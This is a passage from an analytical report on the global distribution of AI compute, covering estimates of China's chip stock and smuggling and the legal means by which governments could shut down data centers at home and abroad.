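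|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, DayOne Kempas, Bridge MY06 | 660 |
| Norway | CoreWeave | 51 |
| Germany | Deutsche Telekom in Munich, JUPITER | 47 |
| Australia | A data center in Melbourne | 47 |
| France | Mistral | 35 |
| Indonesia | Oracle in Batam | 20–40 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | SoftBank, Naver, SK Telecom, E2E Networks | 23 together |
| Switzerland | Alps | 11 |
| UK | Isambard-AI | 5 |

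Together these sites have about 0.9 million H100e, a seventh of the compute outside the US and China. The rest must be at other sites, including the cloud regions that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run around the world, so the order below Malaysia is very uncertain. The UK, for example, is last in the table, but Nvidia names it as a main base of its sovereign AI customers, along with Canada, France, the Netherlands and Singapore. However, customers' chips aren't necessarily in their home countries.

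Planned projects could change the ranking. HUMAIN's plans would give Saudi Arabia more than twice the compute of the Johor sites, and South Korea's national program would add about 650,000 H100e.

Malaysia's growth now depends partly on US policy. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). The department sees a higher risk that chips sent to these five countries will end up elsewhere, so their import records probably need the most correction. It also returned, without acting on them, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have been about 3 percent of the world's compute and, according to ChinaTalk,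 about as much as Chinese companies rent abroad in total.

### Why other estimates differ

Other published shares look similar for the US but range from 5 to 15 percent for China.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs | June 2026 | Chips by location | 72% | about 10% |
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Known large clusters by location | about 75% | about 15% |
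| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggled ones | at least 78% | just over 5% |

The US figure in the last row is the sum of the five largest owners, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

The first two US figures match closely partly by coincidence. For March 2025, Pilz and colleagues put about 75 percent of recorded performance in the US, while the yearly shares above give a customs-based share of only about 64 percent. The customs-based share has since grown, which hides most of that 11-point difference.

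Sampling probably explains those 11 points. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute and consisted of large systems that somebody had reported on, which favours big American companies with record-sized clusters to announce. Countries other than the US and China had only about 10 percent of the dataset's total performance. If China had 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute at the time, the customs data imply that these other countries had 21 to 26 percent, more than twice their share in the dataset.

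For China, the date seems to matter more. The US share rose from 64 to 72 percent, so everyone else's combined share fell from 36 to 28 percent. If China's share fell in proportion, the later figure of 10 percent would have been about 13 percent in March 2025. The difference in dates would then explain three of the five points between the 15 and 10 percent estimates. Sampling would account for the other two, but its effect could go either way. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because so little information is public. *Compute Power by Geography*, an anonymous web page from Visuals for Humans, used the 482 existing clusters with a known location and performance in a later version of that data, and got 77.6 percent for the US and 10.8 percent for China.

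The ownership figure for China is lower mainly because it excludes smuggled chips. Chinese companies officially owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little more than 1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e adds 3.3 percentage points, for a total of between 8 and 9 percent. Its smuggling report uses a slightly higher figure for legal imports and domestic production, around 1.2 million H100e, which raises the total to a little over 9 percent.

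The estimates' different dates make this reconciliation harder. If China's share fell in proportion to the rest of the world's during 2026, the customs data would have put it at about 11 percent at the end of 2025. Explaining the whole difference between 5 and 11 percent would then require about 1.2 million smuggled H100e, almost twice Epoch AI's central estimate but within its 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Foreign companies' chips in China could explain part of the difference instead, since they count towards China's share by location but not by ownership.

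The next table breaks down each difference from the customs figures by cause, in percentage points. It assumes that China's share fell in proportion, and the last column includes whatever the other causes don't explain.

| Estimate | Total difference | Dates | Sampling | Smuggling | Owners instead of places, and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, US | +3 | −8 | +11 | – | – |
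| Pilz and colleagues, China | +5 | +3 | +2 | – | – |
| Ownership, US | +6 | −4 | – | – | +10 |
| Ownership, China | −5 | +1 | – | −3 | −3 |

Counting owners instead of places matters most for the US, since American companies keep many of their chips abroad.

A fourth estimate looks higher because it includes chips outside China. In April 2026, ChinaTalk put the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100e, or 11 to 14 percent of the world total, depending on whether that total counts chips sold through December or through March. ChinaTalk then estimated that more than a third of this compute was in other countries' data centers and used remotely, which would leave less than 1.9 million H100e in China. By November, it had lowered the remote share to about a fifth, which would leave 2.2 million of the April total. With remote chips excluded, the two shares put 7 to 11 percent of the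 world's compute in China, close to the customs-based figure.

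## China's compute

China has more AI compute than any country except the United States, but outsiders find it harder to measure than any other large stock. Chinese companies bought some of the chips from Nvidia and AMD while US export rules allowed it, Huawei and other Chinese designers made others, and smugglers brought in the rest. Together these chips came to about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world total, which is close to the share that customs data suggest.

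### The stock by source

In the next table, the smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI and the other figures come from ChinaTalk.

| Source | Thousand H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460 | 395–570 |
| Huawei chips | 700 | 560–1,100 with the next row |
| Other Chinese chips | 205 | |
| Smuggled chips | 660 | 290–1,600 |
| Total | 2,025 | roughly 1,500–3,000 |

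The range for the total assumes that the errors are independent. Smuggling accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty on the high side.

Almost half of the legally bought compute is in H20s. China imported about 1.5 million of these slow chips, totaling 224,000 H100e. China got half as much compute from 116,000 H800s, an earlier export version that matched the H100 in arithmetic speed. Epoch AI puts legal Nvidia purchases since 2022 at 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's Nvidia figure is about 10 percent higher, partly because it includes purchases from 2020 onward.

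Huawei's share consists of 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a similar total, with 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head has sold 470,000 chips, equal to only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin account for 26,000 to 44,000 H100e each. The smaller designers account for much of the gap between ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.36 million H100e for legal and domestic chips and Epoch AI's estimates of 1 to 1.2 million. Without them, ChinaTalk's total would be 1.16 million.

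Exports of Nvidia's H200 could quickly increase China's compute. Nvidia had US licenses to sell the chip to China but had shipped none by the end of January 2026, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for deliveries since then. An H200 counts as one H100e, so a million of them would add 50% to China's end-of-2025 stock. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million in 2026, which would more than double that stock and give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

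### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei would then make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4 percent as much compute (880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million). That figure would rise to 6 percent if Huawei's compute were at the top of Epoch AI's interval and Nvidia's at the bottom.

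The compute estimate is based on the mix of chips. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so 1.07 million of them provide 540,000 H100e. The 430,000 910Cs, at about 77 percent of an H100 each, add 330,000 H100e.

Huawei's AI chip production depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. A teardown of its 910C chip found memory from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

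H100e probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's less mature software gets less out of the hardware on real jobs. Huawei partly makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Connecting more chips helps with large jobs but doesn't add to the total stock of compute.

If Huawei delivered half of its 2026 output by the end of June, China had about 2.5 million H100e by then, not counting other new chips. The customs data imply about 3 million. Newly smuggled chips, H200s and chips from the smaller designers could explain the difference, but so could an error in either estimate.

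### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about a third of China's total compute. At the upper end of the estimate's interval, smugglers would have supplied most of it. Epoch AI calculated the smuggled total twice, once from evidence of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain and once from evidence of their resale to buyers in China.

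Epoch AI starts its diversion calculation with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Almost 90 percent of that comes from the largest US indictment, against employees of the server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the chips missing at Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that becomes public. Its central guess for this share is 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 percent.

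A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on the guessed detection rate. If three quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest reached China, about 153,000 H100e remain after subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives a total of about 610,000. A rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent gives 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

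Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling the banned chips is legal there, so journalists could find vendors and ask about their business. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips sold. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 145,000. For the months of the H20 ban in 2025, Epoch AI allows for much larger vendors, because one reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. The resale estimate for both years has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

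Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each distribution and averaging the pair, with more weight on diversion. The result is still closer to the resale median, because both distributions have long upper tails and a very high draw from either one raises the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Some of the same cases and news reports support both estimates, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

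ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in compute, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more Blackwells in 2025. Both estimates depend heavily on a few cases. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### Huawei's Horinger data center

Huawei's Horinger campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites that outsiders have studied building by building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute from 910B and 910C chips. The estimate excludes the northern of the campus's three zones because it lacks the cooling equipment typical of AI data centers.

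| Building | Main evidence | Start of operation | Site total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished structure, traces of moving fans | June 2025 | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | The same, and parked cars | May 2026 | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| 5 | Finished structure, traces of moving fans | August 2026 | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |
| 2 | Local government notice, plus three months for installing servers | December 2026 (expected) | 216 MW, 104,000 H100e |
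| 6 | Construction times of similar buildings | February 2028 (expected) | 351 MW, 141,000 H100e |

In a March 2026 image, Building 4 already had cooling towers, but there was no visible water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI therefore didn't count it as fully running until May.

Satellite images don't show how full the halls are, so Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. Building 6, which can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, would then have 76,000 Ascend 950s, or about 38,000 H100e. If all the racks were full, the current estimate for the site would rise from 81,000 to 107,000 H100e. Huawei's own occupancy could differ from the district's, because other operators are there too. Baxtel's directory page *Huawei* lists six China Telecom buildings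 within about 2.6 kilometres.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Horinger had 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. That share is consistent with Epoch AI's August figure of 1.11 million H100e for Colossus 2, but falls to 5.5 percent with the newer figure of 1.475 million. Horinger's share is higher by IT power, at 14 percent, because it gets only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. With slower chips, a given amount of Chinese compute needs more than twice as much power and cooling, which makes it easier to spot from above.

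### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups all companies based in China into one category, so it doesn't rank Chinese owners as it does American ones. The category doesn't imply state ownership. A partial list of Chinese owners has to draw on data about individual sites and clusters.

A campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is larger than Horinger. The data center company VNET built it, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as a speculative owner of the chips. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly used 50,000 Nvidia chips, 30,000 of them H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. Blackridge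 Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* describes a site with Alibaba's own chips.

| Company | Site or cluster | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (speculative) | VNET campus, Ulanqab | 123 |
| Huawei | Horinger | 81 |
| Meituan | 50,000 domestic chips | 38, if all are 910Cs |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei | 32 |
| DeepSeek | 50,000 Nvidia chips | 25 |
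| Alibaba and China Telecom | 10,000 Zhenwu chips | 1.5, at T-Head's average speed |

These add up to about 300,000 H100e, or an eighth of the 2.5 million estimated for mid-2026. State telecom operators such as China Telecom and China Unicom run many data centers, but there is little public evidence on how many AI chips they own.

The missing sites could be large. All the domestic chips made by the end of 2025 would fit into eleven campuses with as much compute as Horinger. The Ulanqab campus has 4 to 5 percent of China's compute, and Colossus 2 has a similar share of US compute, so the largest known sites do not suggest that China's compute is more scattered than America's.

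Announced capacity is a poor guide to where the chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* notes that China can construct a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a gigawatt of Huawei chips would provide about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

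### Small and underused computing centers

China also has many smaller sites. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centers in 2023, along with 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers, the Chinese term for centers built for AI. A national programme steers construction to the less populated west, where electricity is plentiful. Guizhou province alone has gained dozens of data centers in the past few years, including Huawei's largest, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Such clusters narrow an inspector's search, but many of the buildings may house ordinary servers.

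Many small data centers can together hold little compute. Tom's Hardware describes plans for 39 data centers with 115,000 chips in total. One site would get 80,500 of them, and the other 38 would average about 900 each. If China had 500 local centers with 900 H100s each, they would hold 450,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the national stock at the end of 2025. Local centers often have slower chips, which would lower that total. However, the plans required chips that the US had banned, so the largest site may never have received its 80,500.

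Evidence on underuse is weaker. kdwalmsley's newsletter post *"Experts" wrong again* claims that global companies rent China's "excess" data centers, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many AI chips are idle. Horinger's occupancy rate is more useful because it implies that about a quarter of the district's racks are empty. Empty racks, unlike idle chips, add no compute to the total.

### What official capacity figures mean

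Chinese officials give national capacity in exaflops (EFLOPS), or 10¹⁸ operations per second. The figure means little without the number format, because an H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, but 990 trillion 16-bit operations and twice that many 8-bit operations.

Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an official total of 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit format for June 2025. The conversion is

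$$\frac{788 \times 10^{18}}{0.99 \times 10^{15}} \approx 800{,}000\text{ H100e}.$$

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed instead would wrongly halve the result. A separate government target for 2025 is a smaller number, 300 EFLOPS, but it is measured in 32-bit format and would equal 4.5 million H100s at the H100's 32-bit speed. This is not an estimate of AI compute, because the target covers national computing capacity in general and ordinary processors can also do 32-bit arithmetic.

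A government speech, which a reader of ChinaTalk's analysis pointed out, put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If this is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100e, which is between the 1.36 million for legal and domestic chips and the 2 million that includes smuggled ones. Horinger had 19,000 H100e at the time, or about 1 percent of the speech's total.

The increase since June, about 810,000 H100e in six months, is harder to believe. Huawei's output and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling add up to only about a million for all of 2025. The market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year. Officials may have changed what they count, or included chips that arrived earlier.

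### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal under current US rules. ChinaTalk's April estimate of this rented compute was 1.03 million H100e (interval 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than China had from any one of the three sources at home. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 37,000 H100e, more than Alibaba has at Zhangbei.

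This rented compute doesn't belong in China's stock, because the chips already count towards the countries that host them, such as Malaysia and Japan, and towards the cloud companies that own them. It is also a flow of services that can move between providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. ChinaTalk's figure would be 11 percent of that 9 million. ChinaTalk calls remote access the "mother of all uncertainties" in its calculation. Its separate demand-side estimate also came to 2.8 million H100e for domestic and rented compute combined, but ChinaTalk describes that method as less precise, and the matching totals don't confirm how much of the compute is rented.

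### What would narrow the range

Better evidence on how much smuggling goes undetected would help most. If investigators could establish that 20 to 35 percent of smuggling is detected, the simplified diversion calculation would give 440,000 to 770,000 H100e instead of 190,000 to 1.5 million. Audits of a random sample of Asian server buyers would be especially useful, because existing cases come from tips and investigations and can't be used to estimate how common diversion is among buyers nobody has suspected.

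Several Chinese chip designers plan to go public, and their prospectuses could replace estimates of domestic sales with company figures. Nvidia's revenue from China would give a count of H200s sold there within one quarter. ChinaTalk also recommends that the US require cloud companies to identify their customers, which would reduce the uncertainty about rented compute.

The Chinese government is probably the best source on where the chips are. It wants to connect data centers across the country in what Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) calls the National Unified Computing Power Network. Running the network would presumably require a list of sites with their chips and current use. If officials published even compute totals by province and number format, outsiders could compare them with satellite images of the main clusters.

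## Jurisdiction by location and by company nationality

A government that wants to shut down AI chips can base its order on where the chips are or on the nationality of the company that owns them. International law recognises both grounds. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies, even abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies that run data centers as "jurisdictional hooks" through which a government can claim authority over sites in other countries. Such a claim does not guarantee control. Several governments may claim authority over the same data center, and the outcome depends on who can enforce an order, whether the company cooperates, and what the states have agreed with each other.

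### Authority over a place

The argument from territory needs four premises:

1. The chips are inside the country's borders.
2. The government knows the address.
3. The law allows the government to stop the site, or it can change the law in time.
4. Officials can enforce the order without the owner's help.

Jurisdiction by location is strongest in enforcement. The government can get a data center's address from the company or the utility. The utility can then disconnect the site, regulators can withdraw the permits for its generators, and the police can enter the building and switch off any equipment still running. A foreign owner can object but can't keep the site running.

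The legal premise is less certain. A court could suspend an order that has no clear basis in law, and the site might run for months while the case continued. The argument also doesn't show that a government would use its power.

### Authority over a company

The argument from nationality has different premises:

1. The chips belong to a company that the government can treat as its own.
2. The company has more to lose by refusing than by obeying.
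3. Its headquarters can stop the chips without help from people at the site.
4. The host state doesn't prevent it.

A company's nationality can also be unclear, since a US cloud company may run a foreign data center through a local subsidiary that is legally a company of the host country. US export rules address this by using the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters.

A government can press a company to obey through what the company has in its home country. It can prosecute the company's officers, freeze its assets, deny it export licenses or end its public contracts. This works well against a hyperscaler with most of its business in the United States, and less well against a company that has little there except a registered office.

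A US order from June 2026, which didn't require another government's help, is good evidence that a company can respond quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for all users worldwide, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it had done so by the next day.

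The case is weaker evidence that a company would stop its chips. Anthropic turned off two products, but the servers behind them could still do other work. The order was also short. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued, partly because it said the department had exceeded its authority. A pause of one or two years would give courts far more time to intervene.

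The nationality argument is most likely to fail because of the host state. The host can forbid the local subsidiary to comply with the home government's orders, as the European Union has done since 1996 with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It can also seize the site. Headquarters could still lock the cloud software remotely, so the host would probably have to install its own before it could use the chips. That would be easier with Nvidia GPUs, which many companies know how to run, than with Google's TPUs. But even a delay of several weeks would matter little in a pause of a year or more. If the two governments disagree and neither gives way, the host will probably win because its police can control access to the site.

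### Location, ownership and chip origin

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty", 2025), consider the origin of the chips as well as location and company nationality. They ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which supply the accelerators. A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

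The study counts the cloud regions of nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the global cloud market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the providers have 225 regions, and that 132 of these, in 33 countries, have AI accelerators. Of the 33 countries, 24 have hardware suited to training models, and the other nine can only run finished ones.

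The next table compares the regions with Epoch AI's estimates of where the chips are.

| Place | Regions with accelerators | Share of those regions | Share of AI compute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 20% | 72% |
| China | 22 | 17% | about 10% |
| All other countries | 84 (27 of them in the EU) | 64% | about 18% |

The shares differ so much because the census counts a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also omits Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which have much of their compute in very large US sites. This makes the census a poor guide to how much compute a country could switch off, though it is a good guide to where customers can rent AI chips.

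By the strictest definition in the study, a country has compute sovereignty only if the data centers are on its territory and a domestic company runs them. Only the US, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Deloitte, citing Oxford Internet Institute research, says US and Chinese companies manage 90 percent of all AI compute. If the figure comes from the study's census, it is probably a share of cloud regions, not chips.

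The American position looks stronger by company ownership than by location, and strongest by chip design, but the means of control get weaker in the same order. The US has 72 percent of the compute by location, and its largest companies own about 78 percent. Four US companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, designed 97 percent of the compute that the five largest designers sold in the fourth quarter of 2025. Police can enter a building in Texas and a court can fine a company in Seattle, while a chip designer can refuse the next delivery but normally can't switch off a chip it has already sold. The hardware lock that Buterin proposes would make it possible to switch off chips after they are sold.

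Richardson and colleagues studied ownership outside the US by compiling data on 775 data center projects in 123 countries from news, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their investment value, which the study used as a proxy for compute. Among projects with reported AI uses, US companies' share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value.

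These figures are rough because the dataset includes planned projects and 36 percent of the investment value has no known operator. The definition of an operator is also broad, covering both companies that run the facility and those that provide cloud services. The US operators include Equinix, which mainly rents out space for other companies' servers. A US order to Equinix could cut the power to a data hall in Frankfurt, but it wouldn't give the US government authority over the German company whose chips are inside.

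### US export rules and remote access

The US government already tries to control chips abroad through export rules that combine all three levels. The rules apply to advanced chips with a sufficient connection to US technology, and whether a shipment needs a license can depend on the destination or on the buyer's headquarters. Before November 2026, sellers needed licenses to ship to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. They also needed a license to sell to any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The headquarters rule dates from November 2023.

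In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, limited how many chips some of them could get, and restricted where approved cloud companies could put their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

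This left it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). However, the guidance didn't require data centers to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

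A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and extends the headquarters test to companies that rent chips. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center, anywhere outside the US, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or the other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

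$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758\text{ H100s}.$$

Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 would exceed it. Splitting the chips between sites doesn't help if a network lets the sites work as one.

Unlike most export rules, this one can affect chips that are already installed. If a data center starts using them for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The obligation applies to operators who had no part in importing the hardware, and to data centers that US companies run abroad. Operators who already serve such customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt if the exporter reports it.

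By the same reasoning, BIS could in principle issue a much broader order that declares training large models a restricted use for any customer and requires a license to do it on any chip subject to US rules. That would stretch BIS's authority, which is already in doubt. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access has not become law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

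### Three data centers abroad

The following sites differ in how much the US could do if the host government objected.

| Site | Host | Owner of the chips | Main US lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US hyperscaler's cloud region in France | France | US company | An order to headquarters |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | Depends on the contracts | Export licenses, and orders to US partners |
| A Johor data center with Chinese tenants | Malaysia | Assumed here to be a Malaysian company | Export licenses |

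France could shut down Microsoft data centers on its territory without US agreement. If the US acted alone, it would order Microsoft's headquarters to shut them down, and the company would probably feel bound to obey. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, according to a House of Lords Library briefing that quotes him. He was speaking about data, though, and Microsoft could hand over a file more quietly than it could switch off servers that French hospitals and banks may use. France would have strong reasons to forbid a shutdown, and if it did, Microsoft would have to break either French or US law.

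European policy may weaken US leverage over time. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty requirements and is meant to keep non-EU providers away from sensitive workloads. US companies also sell "sovereign" cloud services that promise customers more local control. Whether these services would withstand a US government order depends on details such as who holds the administrator passwords and whether the cloud region can run without software updates from the US.

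Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Filled with current Blackwell chips, it would have around 1.2 million H100e if the gigawatt refers to IT power. If Oracle owns the chips, the US government can give it the same order as for Abilene. If G42 or another Emirati company owns them, the US has authority only over US companies' role in operating the site, and the UAE could replace those companies' staff.

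Export licenses give the US a second way to apply pressure there. The November rule adds a license requirement for the UAE, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The operator of a campus that needs new chips every year has good reason to stay preapproved. During a global pause, however, the US would probably stop deliveries anyway, so threatening to withhold chips would add little pressure. The best it could offer would be to resume deliveries after the pause.

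In Johor, the US may have no American company to regulate, for example if a Malaysian company owns the chips and rents all of them to a Chinese company. The three large Johor sites that probably have Chinese tenants hold at least 660,000 H100e in total, an average of about 290 times the new licensing threshold per site. Their operators will therefore need licenses to keep those customers, and operators who don't get one face restrictions on future shipments, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

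Even full compliance would not reduce the world's compute, because the rule controls who uses the chips, not whether they run. China could order the tenant to stop its work, but not the Malaysian owner to leave the chips idle. Only Malaysia could reliably shut the site down. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would give the government much of what it needs for a register.

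### How much compute the US could reach

About 72 percent of the world's compute is in the US, and the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX own about 78 percent. These shares overlap, so they only set limits on how much compute the US could claim jurisdiction over based on location or ownership. At least 50 percent (72 + 78 − 100) must be both in the US and owned by these companies, and at least 78 percent must be one or the other.

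About 10 percent of the compute is in China, and Chinese companies own nearly all of it, so at most about 90 percent can be in the US or owned by US companies. This raises the minimum share that is both to 72 + 78 − 90, or about 60 percent.

The location figure is from June 2026 and the ownership figure is from the end of 2025, so the next table also gives the limits for matching dates. The limits for the end of 2025 use a US share of 68 percent, which is implied by the yearly customs figures, and a Chinese share of 11 percent. The November 2026 row is extrapolated, assuming that the US kept getting 78 percent of new compute, the hyperscalers' share fell to about 69 percent, and China's share stayed at 10 percent.

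| Date | In the US | Owned by large US companies | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed dates, as above | 72% | 78% | 60–72% | 78–90% |
| End of 2025 | 68% | 78% | 57–68% | 78–89% |
| November 2026 (extrapolated) | 73% | about 78% | 61–73% | 78–90% |

The choice of date hardly changes the total US reach, but it changes how much of that reach depends on other countries. US companies had at least 10 percent of the world's compute abroad at the end of 2025, but the minimum is 5 percent with the November figures. If the ownership estimate were too high and the hyperscalers owned only 64 percent, the large US companies together would own 71 percent. In the mixed-date case, the minimum share that is either on US soil or owned by these companies would then fall to 72 percent, the share on US soil alone.

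The upper limit is almost certainly too high, because it would require US companies to own every chip outside the US and China. Nvidia's sovereign AI customers bought 6 to 7 percent of the world's compute in 2025. If all of that compute is abroad and foreign-owned, the upper limit for the end of 2025 falls from 89 to about 83 percent. Some of these customers may have put their chips in the US, which would make the reduction smaller.

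Richardson and colleagues calculated the US reach in another way. They started with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54 percent of the world's data center capacity was in the US, and added the 48 percent of foreign investment value that US companies operated:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

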